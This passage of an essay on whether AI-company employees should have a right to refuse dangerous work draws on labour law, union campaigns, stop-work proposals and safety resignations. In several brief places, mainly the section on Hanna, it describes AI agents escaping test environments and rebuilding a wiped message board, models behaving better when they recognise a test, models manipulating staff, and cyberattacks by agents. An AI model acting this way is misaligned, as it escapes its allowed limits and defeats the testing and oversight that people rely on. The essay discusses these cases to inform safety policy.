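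Ontario averaged fewer than four work refusals a week in January and February 2020, then received 83 in a single week in mid-March as COVID-19 spread, according to the Toronto Star's *Many Ontario workers are trying to refuse work due to COVID-19 fears*. The Canadian HR Reporter's *When the requirements are not met* reported that by June the ministry had received almost 300 notices during the pandemic and had upheld one that was related to the virus.

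One in 300 is not quite the success rate, because the ministry said employers had often resolved a worker's concern without an order. The ministry also reclassified many refusals as ordinary complaints, which it could investigate without ruling on the worker's right to refuse. It explained in a statement to PressProgress that a hazard has to be present in the workplace when the worker refuses, and that in some cases the virus had not been. Workers usually couldn't tell whether the virus was present. They could see colleagues standing close together, but the ministry treated distancing guidelines as advice and did not enforce them with orders.

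*Fear Factory*, a peer-reviewed survey of 2,000 workers in Alberta, found that workers who had not refused unsafe work cited fear of retaliation as a significant reason. Overall, 16% of workers feared retaliation for using their employment rights, but the figure exceeded 40% in the most dangerous workplaces. Survey figures from the Parkland Institute, an Alberta research centre, suggest that workers saw refusing as riskier than speaking up but less risky than reporting their employer. Some 12% feared the consequences of raising a safety concern with a supervisor, 18% feared refusing unsafe work, and 23% feared complaining to the government.

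Workers who fear punishment for refusing unsafe work sometimes have good reason. *Making worker voice a reality under the Internal Responsibility System* (King, Lewchuk and colleagues, 2019) examines 688 cases in which Ontario workers told the labour board that their employers had punished them over health and safety. In 191 of these cases, the worker had refused work. Only 56 of those workers had gone through the formal procedure. The other 135 said that their employers had punished them after the initial refusal, before anyone took the next step. Because the sample includes only workers who reported punishment, it can't show how often refusals lead to it. It does suggest that many workers who are punished never reach the inspector who is supposed to protect them.

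King and colleagues also interviewed 25 people who had reported retaliation. In four refusal cases, an inspector could not deal with the hazard because the worker had already left the job. OSHA advises American workers to stay at the worksite until the employer orders them to leave, which avoids part of this problem. Most interviewees settled for money, and those who wanted their jobs back did not get them. Earlier research that King and colleagues cite found that labour boards and arbitrators tended to treat refusals as insubordination. They gave at least as much weight to how a worker had raised her concern as to the danger itself.

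### When the right works

The right to refuse works best when other people can check the danger quickly. An inspector can look at worn mesh or test the air in a utility room, and may well agree with the worker. The pandemic refusals failed partly because nobody could easily tell whether the virus was in the building.

The danger must also be imminent. If harm is months away, a worker is expected under the American rule to complain and wait for an inspection, since there is time.

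It matters just as much that the person who refuses is the person at risk. The cleaner's refusal achieves its main purpose, her safety, as soon as she leaves the room, even if her supervisor thinks she imagined the smell and never does anything about it. Ines's refusal would help the strangers she is worried about only if it also stopped or changed the work. The cleaner is also easier to believe because she knows the room and has felt the effects herself.

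Finally, someone with authority has to decide while the decision can still affect the work. In the Ontario example, the cleaner waits near the utility room for an inspector who can order the hospital to make it safe. Deemer and Cornwell went back to work the day after they refused. More than five years passed before the Supreme Court confirmed that the rule they had relied on was valid, and the case then had to return to the trial court to settle whether Whirlpool owed them six hours' pay.

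## Adapting the right to refuse to AI development

The people an AI system puts in danger are usually outside the company, so a right to refuse for AI workers would have to require someone to rule on the concern before a release, as well as protect the refusing worker's job.

As of December 2026, no statute written for AI appears to let employees refuse lawful work because it endangers the public. The refusal clause that Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add to the AWPA covers only orders that the employee reasonably believes to be unlawful. Other proposals cover lawful work, but they depend on companies, union negotiators or a future government project to adopt them.

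### From conscientious objection to an emergency stop

In March 2018, news broke that Google was building AI for the Pentagon's drone surveillance programme, Project Maven, and tech workers across the industry began to organise against projects they opposed. That December, Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018), in *AI Now Report 2018*, asked technology companies to adopt clear policies allowing conscientious objectors to abstain from work without retaliation. They also wanted employees to have a right to know what they were working on. An engineer who improves software for recognising objects in video can't object to its use in drones if nobody has told her about it. But a company can later withdraw such policies, and the recommendation sets out no procedure for deciding whose objection counts.

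Staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying to put a similar right into a union agreement. Nolan (2026) reported in May, in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, that they want an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds, an independent ethics body, and the return of Google's old promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. The campaign followed a deal that lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". A right to refuse only unlawful work would be of little use to these employees, because they object to things the Pentagon may lawfully do.

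The campaign has so far produced no agreement. In a vote of Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind, 98% backed the bid, but the wider staff had not voted. DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to trigger a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes a union official who says management treated the talks as box-ticking, and a DeepMind spokesperson who says the company acted in good faith throughout.

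Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that by 1 December a union vote was approaching. Two employees who support the union told Steinhorn DeepMind now argues that staff may bargain only over holiday pay and hours, not over which projects they work on. If DeepMind is right, the unions could win the ballot and the company would still not have to discuss a right to refuse.

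The DeepMind demand would let employees refuse projects on "moral grounds" without having to prove a danger. That would cover a pacifist, and also Ravi, who fears that an unreadable model will deceive its developers. But the demand would only let them stay off a project they object to, and their colleagues could continue it.

Hastings-Woodhouse would give employees far more power, though only inside the imagined government project. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could have a training run halted by contacting one senior colleague, assigned by rota, who would stop it. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

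The halt would be easy to start but hard to prolong, because whoever called it would have to justify it within about an hour in a report to the project's compliance and risk teams. If those teams found the threat credible, the matter would go within several more hours to the project's board and a designated government official. The board would decide whether to resume after the technical teams gave it a documented argument that continuing was safe.

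Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that somebody might use a safety alarm as cover for sabotage. The project could instead let employees file a pause *request*, which the compliance or risk team would have to review quickly while the training run continued. The choice between the two depends on how fast a dangerous model could do irreversible harm. A request is enough if the harm might take weeks, but the review could come too late if it might take only hours.

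*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating the person who objects from the person who can stop the work. It takes its protection for objectors from Toyota, where any worker can pull the "andon cord" to halt the production line and nobody may punish her for it. An employee who challenged a decision at an AI company would have the same protection, but she could not stop the work herself. That power would belong to an outside supervisor working inside the company and paid from a fund to which all participating companies contributed.

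The supervisor could stop only the actions on a short published list. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the list include starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. For now, they ask companies only to publish who holds which powers, and describe their plan as a start. They present their historical examples, including Toyota's cord, as illustrations, not as evidence that the same arrangements would work in AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption.

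### The French duty to answer an alert

Article L4133-1 of the French Labour Code already requires workers to alert their employer immediately if they believe in good faith that the workplace's products or manufacturing processes pose a serious risk to public health or the environment. The employer must then tell the worker how it intends to respond.

The alert goes into a special register with numbered pages, which makes it hard to remove a page unnoticed. Under French Business Law's *Article D4133-1*, the worker dates and signs her entry, names the product or process, and describes the possible consequences. Under French Business Law's *Article L4133-2*, a staff representative who learns of such a risk must also raise it, and the employer must then examine the situation with the representative.

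Like the German rule on conscience, this one would spare Ines many of her difficulties with American law, because she would need only good faith. A court might have to decide whether an AI model is a "product" under an article that also refers to manufacturing processes, but a legislature adapting the rule could easily settle this in the text.

The rule is much weaker after the alert. It doesn't excuse the worker from the task, and an employer that replied "we have read your alert and will take no action" would apparently have met its duty. France once also let the worker go to the prefect, the state's local representative, if the employer disputed the alert or did nothing for a month, according to OPPBTP's *Article L4133-3 du Code du travail*, a page dated June 2022. French Business Law's *Article L4133-4 of the French Labour Code*, which requires the employer to keep the works council informed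 of alerts, doesn't mention the prefect, so that right probably no longer exists. A worker who meets the conditions can still use France's general whistleblower law.

French law requires a much faster response when the danger is to workers themselves. If there is a dispute over whether the danger is real or how to end it, the works council must meet within 24 hours and the employer must tell the labour inspectorate at once, under OPPBTP's *Article L4132-3 du Code du travail*. If the employer and a majority of the council still disagree, the employer must immediately bring in an inspector. OPPBTP's *Article L4132-4 du Code du travail* lets the inspector issue a formal notice or go to a judge who hears urgent cases.

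In France, a worker who fears for her own safety can get a ruling within days, but one who reports a danger to the public gets only a reply. An AI statute could extend the faster procedure, including the meeting within 24 hours and the involvement of an inspector, to good-faith alerts about public danger.

### How often one person's refusal would matter

If any employee has the power to stop the work for everyone, one who is mistaken can halt a safe project, whereas an employee with only a personal right to refuse may be unable to halt a dangerous project even when they are right. The simple arithmetic below gives a sense of the scale of these errors. All its figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often employees at AI companies misjudge a danger.

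Suppose 200 people can each stop a project, and each has a 1% chance of stopping it by mistake. If they judge independently, the chance of at least one mistaken stop is about 87% (1 − 0.99^200).

The risk of false alarms is a reason to give fewer people this power, but a larger group is also more likely to notice a real danger. If each of the 200 people had only a 5% chance of noticing it, at least one of them would almost certainly do so. A company that cut the number to ten to avoid false alarms would have about a 40% chance of catching the danger.

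It makes more sense to keep all 200 and limit how long one person's stop can last, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. Suppose a reviewer examines each stop within an hour and wrongly upholds 5% of the false ones. The chance of a false stop that lasts longer than an hour falls from 87% to about 10%. The reviewer would also sometimes lift a justified stop, particularly if her bonus depended on the release date.

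Now suppose employees have only a personal right to refuse. Five of them could do a certain task, and each has a 30% chance of refusing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, so the company would fail to find someone for about one in 400 such tasks.

But colleagues don't judge independently, because they read the same test results and talk to one another. If all 200 people in the first example relied on the same faulty alarm and reacted identically, the chance of a false stop would be 1% instead of 87%. The company would also lose most of the benefit of having 200 observers, because they would all miss the same dangers.

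The personal right is much more powerful when refusals are correlated. Suppose the evidence is alarming in one task out of three, and each of the five people refuses those tasks with probability 80% and the others with probability 5%. Each person still refuses 30% of tasks on average, but all five now refuse the same task about 11% of the time, roughly 45 times as often as before. Nearly all of those unanimous refusals concern tasks where the evidence is alarming, and where refusing would do the most good.

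Fear could push the correlation the other way. If the company fires the first person who refuses, the other four may all accept the task, whatever they think of it. A personal right can therefore affect the project as well as the person, but only if the people asked next have seen the evidence and believe they can safely refuse.

### What a workable rule would have to settle

A serious danger to the public from a specific step, such as a training run, a release or the removal of a safeguard, could justify a personal refusal. An objection to the company's whole strategy would not. Requiring a minimum number of deaths would make employees guess whether a danger qualifies, as SB 53 does, so the French phrase "serious risk" is a better model.

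The requirement of imminent danger in workplace safety rules would exclude most AI cases. A rule for AI could instead depend on whether the step an employee refuses to take would be over before an ordinary complaint got an answer, and whether the company could undo it. A company can withdraw a chatbot from its website, but it can't get a model's weights back once it has published them. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly write that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent or constrain it beforehand.

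How sure the employee must be should depend on what she is asking for. Good faith is enough if she wants only a written answer, as in France. If she wants to stay off the task, she should have reasonable grounds, judged by what someone with her expertise would have thought at the time. Stopping the work for everyone for a long period should require evidence that a reviewer can examine, such as test logs or a result that crosses a limit the company set in advance. The rule should expressly protect her even if she makes a reasonable mistake. Otherwise, a court could read it as strictly as the California court read the clause on unlawful orders in *Nejadian*.

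Someone other than her manager then has to rule on the dispute, and AI has no equivalent of the Ontario inspector. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that evaluators who can look and publish still can't stop anything. They propose sending a concern first to a named senior person in the company, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. They don't specify the limits, but an hour is reasonable for a training run in progress, since a run can be paused and resumed. For a release, the company could have 24 hours to answer in writing, and the outside reviewer perhaps three working days to decide. The release would wait until then, so the company would not benefit from delay.

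The employee should keep her pay while she waits. In France, an employer may not dock the pay of a worker who withdraws from danger on reasonable grounds, according to Entreprise et Santé. In an AI company, the rule would have to cover bonuses and equity as well as salary. The company could still give her other reasonable work, which would remove most of the cost of paying her to do nothing.

Reassignment can also become a punishment. A company might move a tester to a billing software team and leave her there after the dispute ends. The rule should therefore let the company remove her only from the disputed task, and let her return afterwards. It should also require a handover if stopping the work would endanger people.

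Whoever takes over the task should be told that a colleague refused it and why, as in Ontario, and should see the evidence the colleague saw. In the arithmetic above, shared evidence is the main reason several people might refuse the same dangerous task. If the company gives the task to an AI agent instead, the notice should go to the manager who approves the result.

Telling the replacement about a refusal makes it harder to keep the refuser's name confidential. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let only the supervisor know who challenged a decision, so that a junior employee can object without suffering for it. In a team of five, everyone will probably guess who refused. The replacement needs the reasons and the evidence, not the name, so the rule could at least keep the name out of the written notice and any published record. It would still need to ban retaliation, in case colleagues guess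 correctly. Details of how to get a model to help with a weapon should go only to people cleared to see them, including the reviewer. The company could still publish that someone had refused and what it decided.

### Three escapes in 200 runs

Hanna tests AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and her company does not release one without her approval. In 3 of 200 test runs, a new agent gets out of its test environment and connects to a computer it was not supposed to reach. Her managers find a faulty network setting, correct it, and ask her to approve the release for Friday, but she refuses.

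She has better evidence than Ravi because the escapes have already happened and left records. A reviewer could read the logs of all three in an afternoon. The measured escape rate is 1.5%, and if the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.3% to 4.3%. These figures don't show how much harm an escaped agent would do. It might have been downloading a harmless software package or looking for passwords.

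Small signs like this can matter. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a UN panel's account of the Hugging Face break-in, report that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from agents in May 2026, but nobody understood what it meant until an audit in July. Hanna also has reason to doubt the repair, because when OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had been using and wiped their message board, the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting. Correcting one network setting closes one way out but may not change the agent's tendency to look for others.

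Suppose her managers run the 200 tests again after the repair and see no escapes. If the repair had done nothing and the true rate were still 1.5%, there would be about a 5% chance of a clean rerun, so this result is fairly good evidence that the repair helped. But it can't rule out a rate of 0.5%, since an agent that escaped that often would still pass all 200 tests more than a third of the time. To be equally confident that the rate was below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 clean runs. If customers ran the agent 100,000 times a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean about 100 escapes daily. The clean runs would also be weaker evidence if the agent could recognise a test and behave better during it. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that models may learn to do this.

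Under the rule sketched above, Hanna clearly has reasonable grounds to refuse. Her managers would have a day to answer her in writing, and the network repair would be a serious but incomplete answer. The reviewer could read the logs, order the 3,000 runs and hold the release until they finished. If the runs took three days, the company would miss its Friday release date by a few days but learn much more about its product. If the agent passed, the reviewer could let the release go ahead even if Hanna still objected, and she would keep her job.

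If Hanna had only a personal right to refuse, the company could ask a colleague to approve the release in her place. The colleague would receive Hanna's reasons, but might find the repair convincing and sign in time for Friday. Hanna's refusal delays the release only because the company's procedure requires her signature, and the company can change who signs. So under the rule, refusing a required approval should temporarily stop the release, and no one else should be allowed to sign until the reviewer has decided.

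### Objections to a right to refuse

Employers could object that "serious danger to the public" is too vague for an industry whose experts disagree about whether its products might kill everyone, so managers would never know which assignments an employee could lawfully decline. Rosenbacke and colleagues' published list would solve this problem for the stop power, since both sides would know in advance which actions the supervisor could halt. But the list will omit dangers that nobody has foreseen, and Ravi's training method might well be one of them. The personal right can be vaguer than the stop power because a wrong decision under it would harm the company much less. Courts already ask whether a truck driver reasonably feared for the public's safety, and expert witnesses could explain test logs to them.

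Employees might also abuse the right. A researcher could stop a rival team's project out of spite, or refuse dull work and call it dangerous. The requirement of good faith, the one-hour limit and the risk of losing the power for reckless use would deter most of this. Ontario's low refusal figures are also mildly reassuring.

Coordinated refusals are harder to deal with. The DeepMind campaign's plans include "research strikes", in which employees would abstain from work on products such as Gemini. If 50 employees used their individual right to refuse on the same day to force Google out of a military contract, the company could fairly call this a strike. A refusal statute should leave such cases to the labour laws on strikes, but it should not treat 50 people as strikers merely because they drew the same conclusion from the same alarming test results.

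The objection about replacement is largely correct when one person refuses alone. In Steinhorn's article, union supporters at DeepMind say its researchers are scarce and the company worries about losing them, though these supporters have an obvious interest in believing this. Current and former Google employees told Nolan that staff have lost bargaining power since 2018. Even that year, it took several resignations and a petition signed by thousands to get Google to give up the Project Maven contract. A single engineer's refusal will usually protect her conscience and leave a record of her reasons, but the project will continue unless her colleagues or a reviewer agree with her.

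Companies' best argument is that if one of them stops a release for six months and its rivals don't, it may lose its competitive position while the public faces much the same danger from a rival's model. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and propose that binding stops take effect only once a set number of companies have signed up. A statute could bind every company in one country, but not those abroad. Hastings-Woodhouse's imagined project largely avoids the problem at home because it has no domestic rivals, but it would still have foreign ones.

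The argument is much weaker against an individual's right to refuse, which requires only a reassignment, or against a stop that lasts a few days. Missing a warning can also be expensive, as OpenAI may find in California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in.

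## Resigning in protest

An employee who can neither change a decision nor be excused from carrying it out can still resign. Nobody can make Ines stay and finish the release, but whistleblower law can do very little for her once she has resigned.

Whistleblower statutes forbid employers from retaliating against employees. If Ines resigns, her employer has not dismissed, demoted or threatened her, so she normally has nothing to sue over, even if the law protected every warning she gave beforehand. The traditional argument for at-will employment also works against her, because on that view the worker's remedy for a bad employer is the freedom to leave, which she has just used.

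### When a resignation counts as a dismissal

The main exception is constructive discharge, a resignation that the law treats as a dismissal because conditions became intolerable. Suppose Ines's manager reacts to her remark about the published framework by cutting off her access to test results, leaving her out of meetings and telling colleagues to avoid her. If she resigns after two months of this, she could argue that the company in effect dismissed her for making a protected report.

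She would have more to prove than a fired employee, because she would have to show that her working conditions were intolerable as well as that her remark contributed to them. The company would reply that she left because she disapproved of the release, and her resignation letter might support that. The more clearly an employee explains that she is leaving because the product is dangerous, the harder it is to claim that her treatment at work drove her out. A company that listens politely, keeps paying her and releases the model anyway has probably not made her job intolerable, even if she strongly objects to the release.

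A whistleblower who is being harassed may be better off staying, at least for a while. If Congress enacted the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, harassment would itself count as retaliation, so she could bring a claim without resigning first.

Resigning also affects Ines's protection for reports she makes afterwards. The AWPA would cover former employees, so she would have a claim if she resigned, warned a federal agency about the model and then found that the company had blacklisted her with other developers. SB 53 is less clear, because its definition of a covered employee does not mention former employees and Ines would no longer be responsible for assessing risks at the company. She would probably also lose access to the company's anonymous internal reporting process. An employee in California who intends both to report and to resign would therefore be better protected if they reported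 before resigning.

### How equity keeps people quiet

For most AI researchers, the cost of resigning is financial. Their companies pay them partly in shares that "vest", or become theirs, on set dates, and anyone who leaves before a date loses the shares due on it. This can deter researchers from resigning in protest without the company having to threaten anybody. It would also be hard to call the loss retaliation, because employees who leave for other reasons lose their unvested shares too.

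Vested shares can also make it harder for an employee to resign. A private company's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so, as Sayidali and colleagues explain, employees often depend on sales that the company organises. Suppose Ines has $600,000 in vested shares and $300,000 due to vest over the next year. If she resigns today, she loses the $300,000. She keeps the vested shares, but she can't sell them until the company arranges a sale, and the company could ask her to sign a broad promise of silence before letting her take part.

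In 2024 OpenAI used a blunter method. It threatened Daniel Kokotajlo's vested shares to get him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and he refused. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI backed down under media coverage, and the law had offered him little protection. This settled the dispute over vested shares, but it did not help employees whose shares had yet to vest, and it left open what a company may demand when it organises a share sale.

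Such agreements can silence people even when no court would enforce them. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March report in which the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, found that employees often don't know that a sweeping confidentiality agreement is unenforceable. The AWPA would stop a company from enforcing one against a whistleblower, but only after she had taken the risk of speaking. Financial regulators can act earlier, because a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule makes it a violation to impose a silencing agreement, whether or not it silences anyone. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty.

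Sayidali and colleagues would add a similar rule to the AI bills, and a sentence making it unlawful retaliation to take back an employee's equity. Both changes would have strengthened Kokotajlo's position, but they would not compensate someone who leaves before her shares vest. It is hard to see how a whistleblower law could do that without paying people to resign.

A stock market listing weakens part of this leverage. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so its employees should eventually be able to sell vested shares without the company's help. OpenAI's listing had slipped towards 2027 by September, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

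### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and helps to build its own successors.

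He criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. Nolan reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff understood them, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to act as responsibly. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry altogether. He considered both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, according to the article, but did not call it fake. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he urged other staff to rethink their own work.

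Coxon left Anthropic after four months. He said in the interview behind Axios' *Scoop* that employees' shares don't start to vest until they have been there for six months, so he received none. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), mentions critics who say he was there for six weeks, which would also have been too short for any shares to vest.

Nobody has published the value of what he gave up. The self-reported median pay of Anthropic's engineers implies roughly $140,000 in shares for six months' work, before any rise in their price. He also gave up whatever would have vested later. He publicly attacked OpenAI, a private company in which he still owns shares, and he may need its cooperation to sell them.

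People often suspect that AI companies use such warnings to exaggerate the power of their products and raise their own value. Coxon told Axios that, after his sacrifice, he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but much weaker evidence that he was right.

*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported more than 150 million views. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he made a nearly identical complaint, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and drew 6.1 million views.

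Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, offers two explanations for why Coxon drew a larger audience than Leike. The first is that Americans had turned sharply against data centres during 2026, which made them more receptive. The second is an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more credible than Leike.

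His colleagues' reactions are better evidence. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on making models do what people intend. He replied that "Jacob is correct here", put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

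All three still worked at Anthropic. Coxon alone could have been an unrepresentative new employee, but their replies made it hard to dismiss his description of what people inside the company believe. Hubinger's 10% is still a personal estimate rather than a measurement, and a colleague's 1% would be too.

### What the law could have done for Coxon

Journalists called Coxon a whistleblower, but he had very little to report that a whistleblower statute would cover. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight.

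He alleged no violation of law, so California's general statute did not apply. A pretraining researcher may well not be a covered employee under SB 53, and that law does not list the readers of X as recipients of protected disclosures. The AWPA would probably not have helped him either, because he was predicting a failure to respond to a danger, not describing one. Even if one of these laws had covered his posts, Anthropic had done nothing to him that he could sue over.

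On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council, which was considering ten bills on AI. Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reports that he appeared voluntarily and in person. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo testified remotely under subpoena. Coxon told the council that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI. He also said that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that staff no longer check it very carefully.

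Turner tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. By his account, Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals. A legislator can investigate that account by asking for the documents and the date of the signature, but can do much less with a forecast about human extinction.

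One of the bills would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after a reported violation, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The council's speaker, Julie Menin, sponsored the bill and had asked Coxon to testify. The bill would not have paid him, because he had not reported a violation. It might help an employee who knows of a violation and can't afford to lose her equity.

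### Sharma and Hitzig

Seven months before Coxon, two researchers had resigned in the same week with much less effect. Mrinank Sharma led safeguards research at Anthropic, where he had worked since August 2023. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* describes his letter as cryptic. In it, he warned of a series of connected crises, including AI and bioterrorism. He wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and that he planned to study poetry. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* also quotes him as writing that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

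Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay in the *New York Times*, she argued that people tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and that advertising based on that information could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. She wrote that OpenAI seemed to have "stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer".

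Hitzig's protest was the easiest of the three to act on. She named a lawful product decision and explained what harm it might do, so OpenAI could have dropped the advertisements or restricted the data behind them. In the passages the press quoted, Sharma did not say which values Anthropic had set aside or when. Coxon objected to the race as a whole, which one company could address only in part. Yet Coxon had by far the largest audience, so a resignation's reach seems to depend less on the complaint's precision than on who confirms it and what the public already worries about.

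### The executives' call to slow down

On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the industry had to improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and made the same promise, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Hassabis said the direction was right but the details still needed work, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

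Amodei told CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo). But Coxon may deserve only some of the credit for this, because the essay gives other reasons. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Amodei feared AI systems able to improve themselves would advance faster than companies could control them, and that he cited the cyberattacks by OpenAI's models in July. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet.

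Those attacks had already changed what executives were willing to say. In July Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had made OpenAI pause its own model training, and then said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei had signed that month's open letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI down. In August OpenAI said it would slow the development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. Both Amodei and Altman had accepted much of the argument before most people had heard of Coxon.

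The July attacks explain the content of the September statements better than their timing. More than six weeks passed between the attacks and Amodei's essay. In that time OpenAI resumed development, and Nolan reports that on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Coxon then resigned, the public and Congress reacted angrily, and within four days Amodei made a commitment. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, judged that the essay wasn't necessarily a direct response to Coxon. The essay's length and its detailed promise about evaluators suggest that Amodei had been preparing it for more than four days.

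The most likely explanation is that the attacks and the speed of progress persuaded the executives, and that Coxon made it harder for them to stay vague. Evidence of when Amodei began writing, or decided to publish, would help settle this. Other explanations are less flattering. Berkowitz quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who thought Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic.

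The statements fell short of what Coxon had called for. According to paddo, Coxon had written that the situation might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. The government did not impose a ban either. Late in September President Trump, who had called fears about AI a "hoax", signed an agreement on voluntary steps that largely leaves the companies to police themselves, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

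Anthropic said on 30 November that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It will also delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, who notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of models would follow once AI began to improve itself in earnest, in which case the waits would total 84 days. The six-week delay is a more substantial concession because it holds up a product that Anthropic's competitors would like to beat. But it came almost three months after Coxon left, and by then Coxon was only one of many people pressing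 for it.

Coxon's resignation more clearly affected what other people said. Hubinger, Marks and Benton published their views in reply to him, and Menin got a witness who could describe two companies from the inside. A future resignation may not have the same effect. Lichtenberg counts at least five notable departures or joint statements over safety since 2023, and none of the earlier ones drew a comparable political response.

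### What the company loses

When a worried employee resigns, the company loses somebody who would have objected to its next decision. Suppose four members of a ten-person team think their project is dangerous. Three resign, and the company replaces them from a pool of applicants in which one in five shares their view. On average, the team will then have 1.6 worried members instead of four. These figures are illustrative, but the number of worried members is likely to fall unless the replacements are as worried as the people who left. The replacements may well be less worried, because a public resignation over safety discourages the most worried candidates from applying.

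Resignations would also weaken a right to refuse dangerous tasks, because a manager would find a volunteer more quickly once the people most likely to decline had left.

How much a company loses depends on who leaves. Anthropic can without much difficulty replace a pretraining researcher who has been there four months, and Coxon had no evident power to hold back a release. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed. If he had left, Anthropic would have lost a team leader who was willing to write publicly that the company had no plan for superintelligence.

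A person who resigns also stops seeing firsthand what the company is doing. Coxon could tell the council in October how carefully staff were checking AI-written code, but by the following October he will have to rely on what former colleagues are willing to tell him. Turner's 25 pages failed to stop Google's deal, but they reached the head of the laboratory before the company had finished reviewing the deal. He will not have that access as an employee when Google negotiates its next Pentagon contract.

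## Formal channels for internal dissent and their record

A dissent channel is a formal procedure for putting a disagreement on record and getting an answer from someone with authority. It should prevent what Alex Turner says happened at Google, which he says signed its Pentagon contract before it had finished reviewing his proposals.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, has run such a channel for decades and has studied it repeatedly, including through a special panel appointed in 2001. The channel is a good comparison for AI because it serves people like Ines, who disagree with their managers about a technical judgement. Employees who want to report fraud or misconduct must go to the inspector general or another office.

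### From filing to answer at the NRC

An NRC employee who helps write or review a document can file a "non-concurrence" while it is still a draft. Once the agency has settled on a position, she can file a "differing professional opinion" against it, as NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment* explains. The NRC set out the procedure for these opinions in a July 2023 directive (NRC, 2023) and has since shortened the deadlines.

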